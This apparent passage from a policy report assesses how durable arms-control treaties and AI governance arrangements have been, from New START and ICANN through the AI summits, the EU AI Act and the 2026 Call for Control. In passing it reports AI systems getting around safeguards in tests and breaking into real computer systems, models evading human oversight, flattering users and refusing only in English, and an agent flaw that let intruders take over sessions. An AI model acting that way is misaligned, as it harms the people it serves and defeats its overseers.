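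Others blame the crisis over Berlin or the French tests, which the Soviet government cited as a justification. The French tests may have been more of an excuse than a cause, since France was far behind both superpowers. The weak promises also made it easier to leave, because by 1961 neither superpower was under a binding commitment or required to consult the other first.

This case applies to AI better than most, because the military stakes were high and each side feared losing its lead. A company or government could observe a pause in training while it bought chips, collected data and planned the next run. Inspectors who looked only for prohibited training would find nothing until the pause ended. An agreement would be safer if it also limited preparations, which is one reason the draft treaty controls chips.

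In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left underground tests legal. Each side could check compliance from outside the other's territory, and the treaty remains in force. It has lasted partly because it let both superpowers continue to develop weapons through underground tests. In AI, the only obvious activity that other countries could see from abroad is the construction of very large data centres.

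### New START

New START was the last treaty to limit the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia. It took effect in February 2011 and allowed each country up to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each country could carry out up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory. They also exchanged data twice a year and notified each other when they moved weapons.

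The United States and Russia kept complying with New START after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, even though relations had become much worse, and both met the treaty's limits by the 2018 deadline. This is good evidence of durability under moderate pressure, although the limits were close to what each country's planners thought it needed. In 2021, two days before the treaty was due to end, the two governments extended it by five years. The text allowed no further extension.

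Verification under the New START treaty broke down before its limits on nuclear weapons did. The United States and Russia suspended inspections in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. In August 2022, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia refused to let them resume. It suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023 but said it would stay within the limits. The United States responded by withholding its own data. As a result, neither country could confirm the other's compliance as reliably as before, although enabling this was part of the treaty's purpose.

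In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe New START's limits for one more year after the treaty ended, if the United States did the same. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor. In this report's terms, it was diluted from 2022 or 2023 and then ended on schedule.

The war in Ukraine is the most direct explanation for the loss of inspections, and Russia cited American support for Ukraine as a reason. But the two governments already disagreed about what should follow the treaty. American officials wanted limits that covered China, which was expanding its arsenal and refused to take part. Russia objected to American missile defences and wanted to discuss the British and French arsenals. Because the treaty had a fixed end date, it lapsed when the two governments failed to agree. Without that date, it might have survived in its weakened form, since one government would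 have had to decide to leave.

In Fearon's model, short agreements are easier to negotiate. The drawback, as New START shows, is that the parties may have to renegotiate when relations are at their worst. For AI, a fixed end date may still make sense, because limits based on today's models and chips could soon be out of date. A safer design would let the agreement continue until the parties replaced it but require them to revise its technical limits often.

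New START's inspections are a less useful model for AI. Its inspectors counted missiles and bombers, which governments own and take years to build. AI inspectors would have to check how private companies use their chips, which is much harder to see. Both sides accepted a pause in New START inspections because of the pandemic, but the pause became permanent after relations deteriorated. An AI agreement would therefore need a backup method of verification that doesn't depend on visits.

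### ICANN and the Russian domains

ICANN, a non-profit based in California, coordinates the internet's system of names and addresses. Companies, technical experts, civil society groups and governments help make its policies, though governments mostly have an advisory role. The US government supervised some of its central functions until 2016. ICANN's basic promise is to run the system neutrally, so that the same address leads to the same place everywhere.

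On 28 February 2022, four days after the full-scale Russian invasion began, Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke the main Russian domains, including ".ru". It also asked for the shutdown of servers in Russia that help computers find internet addresses. Ukraine argued that this would help stop Russian propaganda and cyberattacks. Much of the world sympathised with Ukraine, and many Western companies were leaving Russia.

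ICANN refused within days. Its chief executive, Göran Marby, replied that ICANN existed to keep the internet working and had no power to impose sanctions. He added that globally agreed policies did not allow it to disconnect a country's domain at another government's request. The organisation that distributes internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East also declined to act against Russian networks.

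Supporters of multi-stakeholder governance can reasonably count this as a success. No single government could order the change through ICANN's own procedures, and the organisation earns most of its income from fees on domain names rather than from government contributions. ICANN could also cite a clear existing rule, and refusing would have been harder if it had needed to invent a policy during the war.

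But keeping the promise was also in ICANN's interest. If ICANN had removed Russia's domains, other governments would have had a strong reason to build separate systems, and ICANN would have lost much of its purpose. Removing them might also have cut ordinary Russians off from independent news while doing little to stop government hackers. Most importantly, the request came from Ukraine, not the United States, whose laws ICANN must obey. The episode therefore shows that ICANN could resist a sympathetic government with little power over it, but not what would have happened if Washington had made the same demand.

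An AI testing body could copy ICANN's independent income and clear rules, but ICANN's incentives would be harder to copy. Almost everyone who uses the internet benefits from a single system of addresses, and a country that leaves it loses contact with the others. Leaving a testing scheme cuts a developer off from no one and may let it release its models sooner. Governments also have stronger military reasons to interfere with an AI developer than with a directory of internet names, and those most likely to interfere have legal authority over the leading developers.

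## Summits, safety institutes and EU law: surviving by asking less

Most of the best-known AI arrangements from 2023 and 2024 still exist, although several of the governments behind them have changed. As with the idle trade organisations that Gray studied, their survival is weak evidence of what they still do. At the first AI summit, in 2023, 28 countries and the EU endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. The New Delhi declaration of 2026 has 91 endorsers, but governments promised less in New Delhi than at the first two summits.

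### How to recognise dilution

Parties dilute an arrangement when they reduce, postpone or blur the duties in it, and this can look like sensible adaptation. To tell the two apart, a researcher can list the demanding duties in the original text, with who owes each one and by when, then check for them in later texts and in what the parties did. If the parties replaced a duty with one that is about as demanding and serves the same purpose, they have adapted. If they dropped the duty, removed its deadline or changed "we will" to "we take note", they have diluted it, unless the problem it addressed has gone away.

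Institutes' names and signature counts are poor substitutes for this comparison. An institute can drop "safety" from its name and keep testing the same models, and a text may attract more signatures because it has become easier to sign.

The comparison should start from when the parties made the promise. France and Germany weakened the AI Act while governments were still negotiating it, which made the law shallower but broke no commitment. Postponement is harder to judge because a duty may depend on unfinished preparations. A delay looks more like adaptation if the parties set a new date and do the missing work, and more like dilution if they postpone the duty again when that date arrives.

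### What governments promised at each summit

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), countries including the United States and China warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They were particularly concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and the difficulty of controlling such models. Yet they agreed only to study shared risks, develop national policies and meet again, and they left each country free to choose its own approach.

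A smaller group went further on the summit's second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that ten countries and the EU, without China, discussed testing new models with the leading developers. The governments recognised that they had a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate frontier models before and after release. They also planned to share the results, where this was safe, with other countries where the models would be used. Carrying out these plans would take money and skilled staff, and a government might have to tell others about dangerous weaknesses in its own companies' products.

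In Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU set out plans to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without adequate safeguards (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). Their examples included models that could help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight. They stated an "ambition" to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. MLex (2024) reported that China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreement.

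An agreed threshold would have made the general warning much easier to apply. Governments could have decided, for example, that a model crosses the threshold if it enables untrained people to produce a dangerous pathogen. Anyone with the test results could then have identified a developer that released such a model without safeguards, and asked the developer's government why it had allowed the release.

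The deadline passed in February 2025. In the Paris statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025), the signatories praised the earlier summits and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there", but they offered no thresholds and did not discuss severe risks. The only specific danger they promised to keep addressing was AI's effect on the integrity of information. Their new projects were a platform for public-interest AI, work on AI's energy use and a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs.

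The full text of the next declaration, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026), does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". The closest passage calls a better understanding of "potential security aspects" important and recognises "industry-led voluntary measures". The endorsers mostly "take note" of voluntary initiatives, such as a collection of tools for trustworthy AI and a charter on access to AI resources. Companies made separate "frontier AI commitments" in New Delhi, but TIME found that these did not overtly mention earlier summits' attempts at coordination.

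| Summit | Endorsed by | Severe risks in the main texts | Most demanding plan for governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; ten and the EU for the testing statement | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | See that outsiders test models before and after release, and share results |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU for the ministers' statement | Help with chemical or biological weapons; evading human oversight | Propose thresholds for severe risk before the Paris summit |
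| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | None | Launch a public-interest platform and study energy and jobs |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 91 countries and organisations | None | None beyond continued cooperation |

#### Who refused, and who came back

China signed the Paris summit's statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused, apparently for opposite reasons. A British spokesperson complained that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did too little on national security. The American government gave no official reason, according to the Law Gazette. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the Americans disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity and the environment.

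Both hold-outs endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later. Britain's decision is hard to square with its complaint about Paris, because the newer text is no clearer on governance and does not mention national security. The American decision is easier to understand. According to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, the head of the US delegation, Michael Kratsios, told the summit that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI. The declaration required nothing of his government, so it could endorse the text and still hold that position.

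Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, judged the agenda more harshly. Dawn reported that she took the broad support, especially from the United States, as a sign that the industry approved of it. Nothing in the text shows that companies shaped it, but the United States did resume its support once the text asked for very little.

Some participants thought the declaration still had value. In Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure trustworthy robust AI* (2026), the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls its commitments "not completely inconsequential" and urges countries to build binding law on them. The ozone regime is a precedent. It too began with a convention that required little, and its parties agreed to binding cuts within two years. But over a similar period, the governments at the AI summits went from planning risk thresholds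 to not mentioning risk.

#### Why the texts became weaker

The shift began before the change of government in Washington. In October 2024, a month before the American election, Csernatoni (2024) observed in *The AI Governance Arms Race* that the French organisers had played down safety in favour of economic growth. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, traces France's change of position to 2023. France had proposed extending the AI Act to general-purpose models, but about 18 months later it joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules. In between, the French developer Mistral had raised €105 million. One of its founders, a former French digital minister, warned that compliance costs could kill the company.

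Commercial competition therefore seems to have weakened support for the safety agenda before President Trump returned to office. His administration added to the pressure. At the New Delhi summit, Kratsios (2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*) welcomed the move from "safety" to "action" to "impact", though he doubted the new labels were much more than cosmetic. He wanted governments to go further and replace what he called an atmosphere of fear with hope.

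The summits' defenders can describe the same change as adapting to a wider membership. The British organisers limited Bletchley to about 100 people from 30 countries, whereas Paris drew more than 1,000 participants from over 100. Many of the newcomers have no frontier developers to regulate and care more about access to chips, data and skills. A summit that ignored them would have little claim to be global. Scientific work on severe risks continued elsewhere, for example in the International AI Safety Report, whose first edition appeared a week before the Paris summit.

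This defence is unpersuasive because governments accepted no comparable duties on access, such as providing a fixed amount of computing power for poorer countries. The charter on access to AI resources is explicitly non-binding. The summit series was diluted because the Seoul threshold plan was dropped from the agenda and nothing of similar weight replaced it. But the original promises were modest, which limits how much governments could take away.

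The summits themselves look secure. After Paris, some European officials told CSIS that they might ask for the series to end, yet two more countries have since agreed to host. The next summit is in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to digitalswitzerland's *Geneva AI Summit Scheduled for June 21 and 22, 2027* (2026). The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and includes safe use of AI in one of the summit's two priorities. Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* names the United Arab Emirates as host for 2028. The Paris call of November 2026 put safety back into a joint text, but France arranged that meeting outside the annual series. If governments in Geneva adopted risk thresholds and a date, they would restore the most demanding item they had dropped.

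### Government institutes under new names

The testing institutes faced a more direct challenge, because new governments disliked the word "safety" and some of the work it covered. In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. In December, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

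Two of these changes affected the institutes' work as well as their names. Kraus notes that the British institute said it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", although it had promised in 2023 to study bias and misinformation. CAISI, originally created to assess the dangers of AI, also took on the task of guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

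#### What the institutes went on testing

Technical work continued nonetheless. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published their findings. In September 2025, after both institutes had been renamed, OpenAI and Anthropic described further work with them. CAISI, the American body, had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. Combined with another attack, the flaws let an intruder take control of the user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The British institute tested safeguards against biological misuse and reported more than a dozen weaknesses to OpenAI.

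CAISI has also gained access to more developers. The American government made its first testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, under President Biden. According to Tanner and colleagues, it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, under a president who had criticised Biden's approach to AI.

The international network has also run joint exercises. Its members first tested a Meta model, Llama 3.1, in November 2024. They then tested two models in ten languages, and by July 2025 they had completed an exercise on AI agents that covered fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity. The members mainly wanted to find out why institutes get different results from the same test. For instance, if a model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in another language, testing only in English would make it look safer than it is. The network's later paper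 on automated evaluations, which NIST published, continued this work on methods.

#### Whether that counts as durability

The best argument for calling the institutes durable is that their central activity continued under real pressure. The American institute was vulnerable because a new president could have closed it without asking any other government. Its staff found work that the new administration also wanted. A flaw that lets a criminal take over someone's computer matters to officials who care about security, whatever they think of "AI safety". The institutes' new names may also have protected the tests by separating them from political disputes over bias and misinformation.

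A good argument against it is that governments kept the tests that served their new priorities and, in Britain, dropped at least one subject that did not. In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek weaker and less secure than American ones. The tests may well have been sound, but the results also helped the administration promote American AI abroad, so they don't show that CAISI would publish findings the administration disliked.

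Continuing the work also cost governments little. Chatham House points out that Britain's initial £100 million for its institute, spread over two years, is less than large developers spend in a week. CAISI also does not control the American government's newest arrangement for early access to models. Tanner and colleagues report that the executive order of June 2026 puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge of it and gives NIST, CAISI's parent body, only a consultative role. The order does not mention testing directly.

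The two national institutes' security testing has continued so far, including under an American administration hostile to much of the original agenda. In Britain, the wider work on social harms was diluted. The plan to share results with other affected countries is harder to assess, because governments may share them privately. The public record became less detailed in at least one respect, since the institutes published their own joint reports on the 2024 tests, whereas the September 2025 accounts came from the companies.

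The network's joint exercises have survived, but members' commitment to them remains untested. The exercises used models that were already public, so no developer had to delay a release and no government had to confront one of its own companies.

### A G7 process that leaders stopped mentioning

The Hiroshima AI Process, by contrast, has continued its technical work while political attention moved elsewhere. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies and the EU, created it in 2023 in response to generative AI. It produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers, which Kraus describes as heavily weighted towards reducing risk. The code covers testing for biological threats, cybersecurity and models that could copy themselves. Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, said the code was "built heavily upon" promises that leading companies had already made to the White House. The code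 therefore added little to those companies' commitments from the start.

In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, launched a framework for developers to report how they apply the code. Twenty organisations submitted reports in the first round, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese companies. The OECD publishes the reports but does not audit them. Readers can compare what developers choose to disclose, but cannot tell from a report alone whether a company ran the tests it describes.

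G7 leaders paid less attention to severe risks that year. Their statement at the 2025 summit in Canada dealt mainly with prosperity, adoption and energy, and Kraus found that it did not contain the word "safety". The reporting framework was updated in May 2026, around a meeting of the G7's digital ministers. A month later, the leaders met at Évian, where they had lunch with executives from several leading developers and adopted nine declarations. Tanner and colleagues note, however, that the leaders' texts did not mention the process.

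Although Évian was partly a retreat from regulation, leaders called for protections for children, including age-appropriate products and coordinated action against AI-generated abuse material. They also wanted advanced economies to have compatible rules on child protection. These could become demanding commitments, but they do not replace tests for biological threats or self-copying models.

The leaders' part of the Hiroshima Process was diluted. Their joint texts no longer support the detailed work on severe risks that they began in 2023. The reporting framework is still active, and officials updated it in 2026, but it has yet to prove durable. A large company can fill in the questionnaire with little effort and faces no penalty for leaving out an embarrassing answer. A better test would be whether a developer kept reporting after its answers had helped a regulator or a competitor.

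### Whether legal force helps

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI combine a voluntary code of practice with legal duties. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the code under the Commission's AI Office, and around 1,000 participants contributed, including developers, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups. The drafters published three drafts for comment, starting in November 2024, and the final code on 10 July 2025. The final code was over two months late and came about three weeks before the legal duties began.

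The participants did not have equal influence. Developers of general-purpose models had dedicated workshops with the drafters, and the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained that this gave them privileged access. The code also became narrower. An early draft included large-scale discrimination among the risks that developers of the most powerful models had to address. The final version specifies four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. This change came before any company had signed, so it made the code less demanding without weakening an existing commitment.

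The code's safety chapter nonetheless contains something close to the threshold plan from Seoul. Signatories must define levels of risk in advance and explain which levels they will accept. Ministers in Seoul wanted governments to help identify common thresholds, but under the code each developer sets its own, subject to the AI Office's supervision.

#### Signing all, part or none of the code

By early August 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed all three chapters of the code, which cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. None of the largest Chinese developers had signed.

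If the code had been the only instrument, Meta could have avoided its requirements by not signing. Under the Act, Meta must still document its models, respect copyright law and, for the most powerful models, assess and reduce serious risks. It has to demonstrate compliance in another way, and the Commission has warned companies that have not signed to expect more requests for information. xAI is in the same position on transparency and copyright. The Act's legal force did not persuade either company to accept the whole code, but it greatly reduced what they could gain by staying out.

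#### What the EU postponed

Kraus reports that the Trump administration lobbied against implementation of the EU AI Act and that Sweden's prime minister called for a pause. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year delay. The Commission refused, and the duties on general-purpose models began on schedule the next month. But in November it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that delayed other parts of the Act.

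The package took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), days before the rules on many high-risk uses would have applied. It changed some of the law's main duties more than others.

| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
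| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Ban on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material | Not in the original Act | December 2026 |

The Commission had a practical reason for the delay. European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply, and a company that built its own system in 2026 might have had to rebuild it later. Chatham House puts more weight on politics, citing industry pressure, worries about growth and fear of an American backlash. Both explanations can be true, because the unfinished standards gave governments that wanted a delay a respectable reason to support one.

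The high-risk duties were diluted, since companies gained 12 to 16 months in which they did not have to comply. The dilution could still be temporary, because the amended law sets fixed dates. The new ban also adds a duty that companies did not have before. If the standards are complete by late 2027, a second postponement then would be much harder to defend as adaptation.

#### Powers that began in August 2026

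Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. It can order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some transparency rules, such as those on telling people when they are dealing with AI, also took effect that day.

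These powers are too new to have a meaningful enforcement record. The Commission rarely moves quickly against a large company. Under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, it opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, of €120 million, two years later. A lack of fines under the AI Act in the first few months of these powers would therefore not show that the Commission had given in to pressure. The duties on general-purpose models have held only in the sense that they started on time and the EU did not weaken them in the Omnibus.

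The institutions that made the AI Act could also weaken it, but because it was law, they had to do so openly. The Commission had to publish a proposal, the European Parliament and the member states had to approve it, and the amendment specifies which duties will start late and when. At the summits, governments could drop the threshold plan without voting on it or explaining why.

The EU may also have kept the duties that its own companies minded least. Rules on high-risk uses affect thousands of European businesses that develop or deploy AI, while rules on general-purpose models fall most heavily on a few American developers. This made the general-purpose rules easier to defend within Europe but more likely to provoke American retaliation. In February 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and other measures against foreign rules that, in his view, discriminate against American technology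 companies. The Commission has not yet faced the hardest choice, which is whether to restrict a leading American model while European exporters are under such a threat.

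## Cooperation without the leading AI powers, and between them

The European Commission can order an American model off the EU market because the EU has a law and several hundred million potential customers. Most international arrangements on AI have neither, and the United States has declined to support several of them. Without American help, countries can still pool research, agree on tests and prepare for accidents, but they can do little to limit the training of frontier models, because the United States and China hold about 90% of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters.

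### A panel the United States voted against

The UN General Assembly created its scientific panel on AI without a vote in August 2025, when President Trump was already in office. Six months later the American delegation asked for a recorded vote on the panel's 40 members. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that 117 countries voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote, so only about three-fifths of the membership voted in favour, though that group included China, Russia and America's European allies.

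Lauren Lovelace, the American representative, called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", Desmarais reports in *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm*. She said AI governance was not for the UN to dictate, and that the organisation should focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than on the technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

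Her objection applies better to a regulator than to this panel, which is not allowed to prescribe policy. But scientific bodies can make later regulation easier. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which also avoids prescribing policy, published its first assessment in 1990, and governments adopted the UN climate convention two years later. A government that wants no global rules on AI therefore has some reason to oppose even a panel that only writes reports.

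The vote made little practical difference. Two American professors, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, sit on the panel, because members don't represent their governments. Their terms run until February 2029, a month after President Trump is due to leave office.

The panel presented its first report in July 2026. Tanner and colleagues highlight its finding that the length of software tasks that AI agents can handle is doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lag behind. The report also documents links between severe mental health harms and sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree with users. The co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence.

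One of the report's main arguments is that by the time evidence of a risk is clear, it may be too late to act. An annual report is a slow way to address that problem, but the panel can also publish shorter briefs. In September it released one on AI safety and the loss of human control, according to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026). It was not among the three briefs that Tanner and colleagues had listed in August, so the panel seems able to add urgent topics within a few months.

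#### One more meeting of the Global Dialogue

Participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues pointed out that the panel has a three-year mandate, while its companion body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is currently authorised to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027. They also thought the Dialogue's future was unclear because the UN's leadership is changing.

The United States attended the first meeting, in Geneva, only at working level. Its speaker was Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, who emphasised adoption, economic growth and individual liberty. Her rank is weak evidence of American indifference, because the EU also sent an official, the head of the Commission's digital department. The two speeches are more informative. The EU's official warned of a race to the bottom and asked for a credible scientific baseline, which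 the United States had voted against.

The General Assembly can renew the Dialogue without American consent because no country has a veto there. Renewal would be a modest achievement, since neither the panel nor the Dialogue requires the United States to change anything it does. Their durability will not be tested until a report or a negotiated text would require some government to do something burdensome.

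Smaller countries can still benefit. Several participants saw Geneva as the first real opportunity for governments in the global South to influence AI governance. A ministry that cannot afford its own experts can use the panel's findings to write national rules or question a supplier, whether or not the United States accepts them.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

In September 2026, with world leaders gathering in New York for the UN's annual meeting, a group of governments asked for more than reports. Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched the appeal on 21 September. The full text is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It opens with recent cases in which AI systems got around safeguards in tests and broke into real computer systems, and it makes three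 requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make expertise available in every region.
- UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when models cross capability thresholds.

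The third request revives the plan for common risk thresholds, the most demanding item that the AI summits had dropped. However, the leaders set no thresholds themselves and gave no date for setting them. The Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the Call is not binding and creates neither a UN agency nor a mandatory testing regime.

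The leaders also address their call for "mandatory" testing to companies, although only a government can compel an unwilling company to test. They did not promise to pass laws requiring it. Signing was therefore easy for countries with no frontier developer, which asked foreign companies to accept delays and committed to little themselves. The European Commission is a partial exception, because EU law already requires developers of the most powerful models to assess serious risks.

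#### Who signed

The official list at launch had 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland appears twice because its president and prime minister both signed. The other countries are Norway, Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

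France was not on that list. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Britain, Japan and India were also missing. The text stayed open for endorsement, and a day later Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reported 21 countries, so one more may have joined overnight.

France had not signed, but President Macron argued for much the same thing. He told Pope Leo XIV that the world needed an international AI organisation to keep the best models from ending up "in the hands of a few", according to 24 Chasa's *Макрон иска създаване на международна организация за контрол на изкуствения интелект*. Support for such an institution therefore extended somewhat beyond the signatories.

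The signatories have only part of the roughly 10% of known computing power that is outside the United States and China. Even if they all kept every promise that might follow from the Call, most frontier training would continue outside the arrangement.

#### The comparison with nuclear inspectors

Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The Call's supporters lack the backing from both leading powers that the IAEA had from the start. The United States proposed the nuclear agency in 1953, and the Soviet Union joined at its foundation. Its inspectors mainly check that countries without nuclear weapons are not secretly building them. The five recognised nuclear powers accept inspections only at civilian sites they choose to offer.

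An AI agency would have the opposite priority. The Call is most concerned with models from the leading powers, so inspectors would have to start in the United States and China. An institution that inspected only willing members would not control frontier AI, but it could still be useful. For example, it could train evaluators and agree on what counts as a serious incident, so that inspectors were ready if either country later accepted inspections.

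Some critics think the effort is misdirected. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, told reporters that a world agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He would rather see the EU and the United States enforce existing law, including laws against hacking, and threaten executives with prison or their companies with fines in the billions (cash.ch, *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*). He is right that the EU has powers it has barely used. But his proposal also depends on American prosecutors, so it solves the hold-out problem no better than the Call does. Governments can also enforce their laws while they negotiate.

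#### The same countries again in November

This coalition has grown slowly. About 50 people took part in President Macron's online meeting of 9 November, which produced the Paris call. According to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*, six states signed it: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. All except France had already endorsed the Call for Control. The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, along with US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, took part but were not among the listed signatories.

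The new element in Paris was that American developers, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a text that their own government did not. Countries outside the leading powers can therefore get promises from the firms that matter without waiting for Washington, but the American government can overrule those firms.

It had done so five months earlier, in June, when the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a potential security problem. Anthropic took both models offline but said publicly that the concern did not justify the order. KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026) describes how the order overshadowed the discussion of AI at the G7 summit the following week. President Macron called the order "strictly nationalist" but welcomed the American admission that frontier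 models could be dangerous. He also promised more money for French AI in case cooperation broke down.

An international testing body could face the same kind of order. If its evaluators were foreign nationals, the American government could end their access within a day, even if the developer was willing to let them continue. European governments would be unable to use the model as well as unable to test it. A country that builds its own frontier developer reduces this dependence but also adds a competitor to the race that the Call's supporters want to manage.

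### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

The United States and China have also each built their own group. Each group has attracted more than 20 members, but they offer different things.

| | Pax Silica | World AI Cooperation Organization |
|---|---|---|
| Led by | United States | China |
| Origin | Declaration of December 2025 | Chinese proposal of July 2025 |
| Members | 24 signatories by June 2026 | 29 countries signed the founding agreement in July 2026 |
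| Form | Non-binding declarations, coordinated by the State Department | An international organisation, probably based in Shanghai |
| Stated purpose | Secure supplies of chips, minerals and AI | Deepen cooperation on AI innovation |
| Sources | Tanner and colleagues; VOA | Tanner and colleagues |

#### What Pax Silica's members have agreed to do

Pax Silica began as a small group of American partners, including Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore and Israel. The State Department said at the time that it wanted to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that could use their position to pressure other countries. Ten more partners, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands, joined at the June 2026 summit. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement.

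The declarations came with some money. In July the State Department invited bids for three projects worth between $1 million and $50 million each. It wants a digital platform that records where chips, AI equipment and critical minerals come from and speeds their shipment. Panama's ports and customs service will try it first, and it will expand to other members if the pilot works.

In November ten of the governments went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The State Department announced it four days before President Trump met President Xi. VOA (2026), the American government's broadcaster, reports that the signatories agreed to cooperate against the theft and smuggling of AI technology and to protect the ports, power supplies and networks the industry relies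 on. They also called for coordinated action against "economic coercion".

The signatories do not include the Netherlands or Taiwan, whose companies ASML and TSMC dominate two of the most concentrated steps in chip production. The EU and Germany, which had joined Pax Silica in June, did not sign either. The smaller group may find it easier to agree on security measures, but it would need help from other governments to control the supply of advanced chips.

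Asked about the declaration, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings.

#### What China offers

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and President Xi promoted it at that year's Asia-Pacific summit, where the United States skipped the leaders' sessions. At a UN event in Geneva in July 2026, a Chinese government research academy also invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating AI models. Later that month, China's planning agency published an action plan for AI cooperation covering eight areas, including computing and security.

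The organisation's members have signed a founding agreement, so it may acquire a permanent staff, which is the best predictor of survival in Debre and Dijkstra's data. But Chinese officials describe it as a platform for cooperation on innovation, which lets members benefit without giving up much. Its first serious test might come if members asked China to share computing power or models that Chinese companies wanted to keep for themselves.

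#### Replacing broad cooperation, or adding to it

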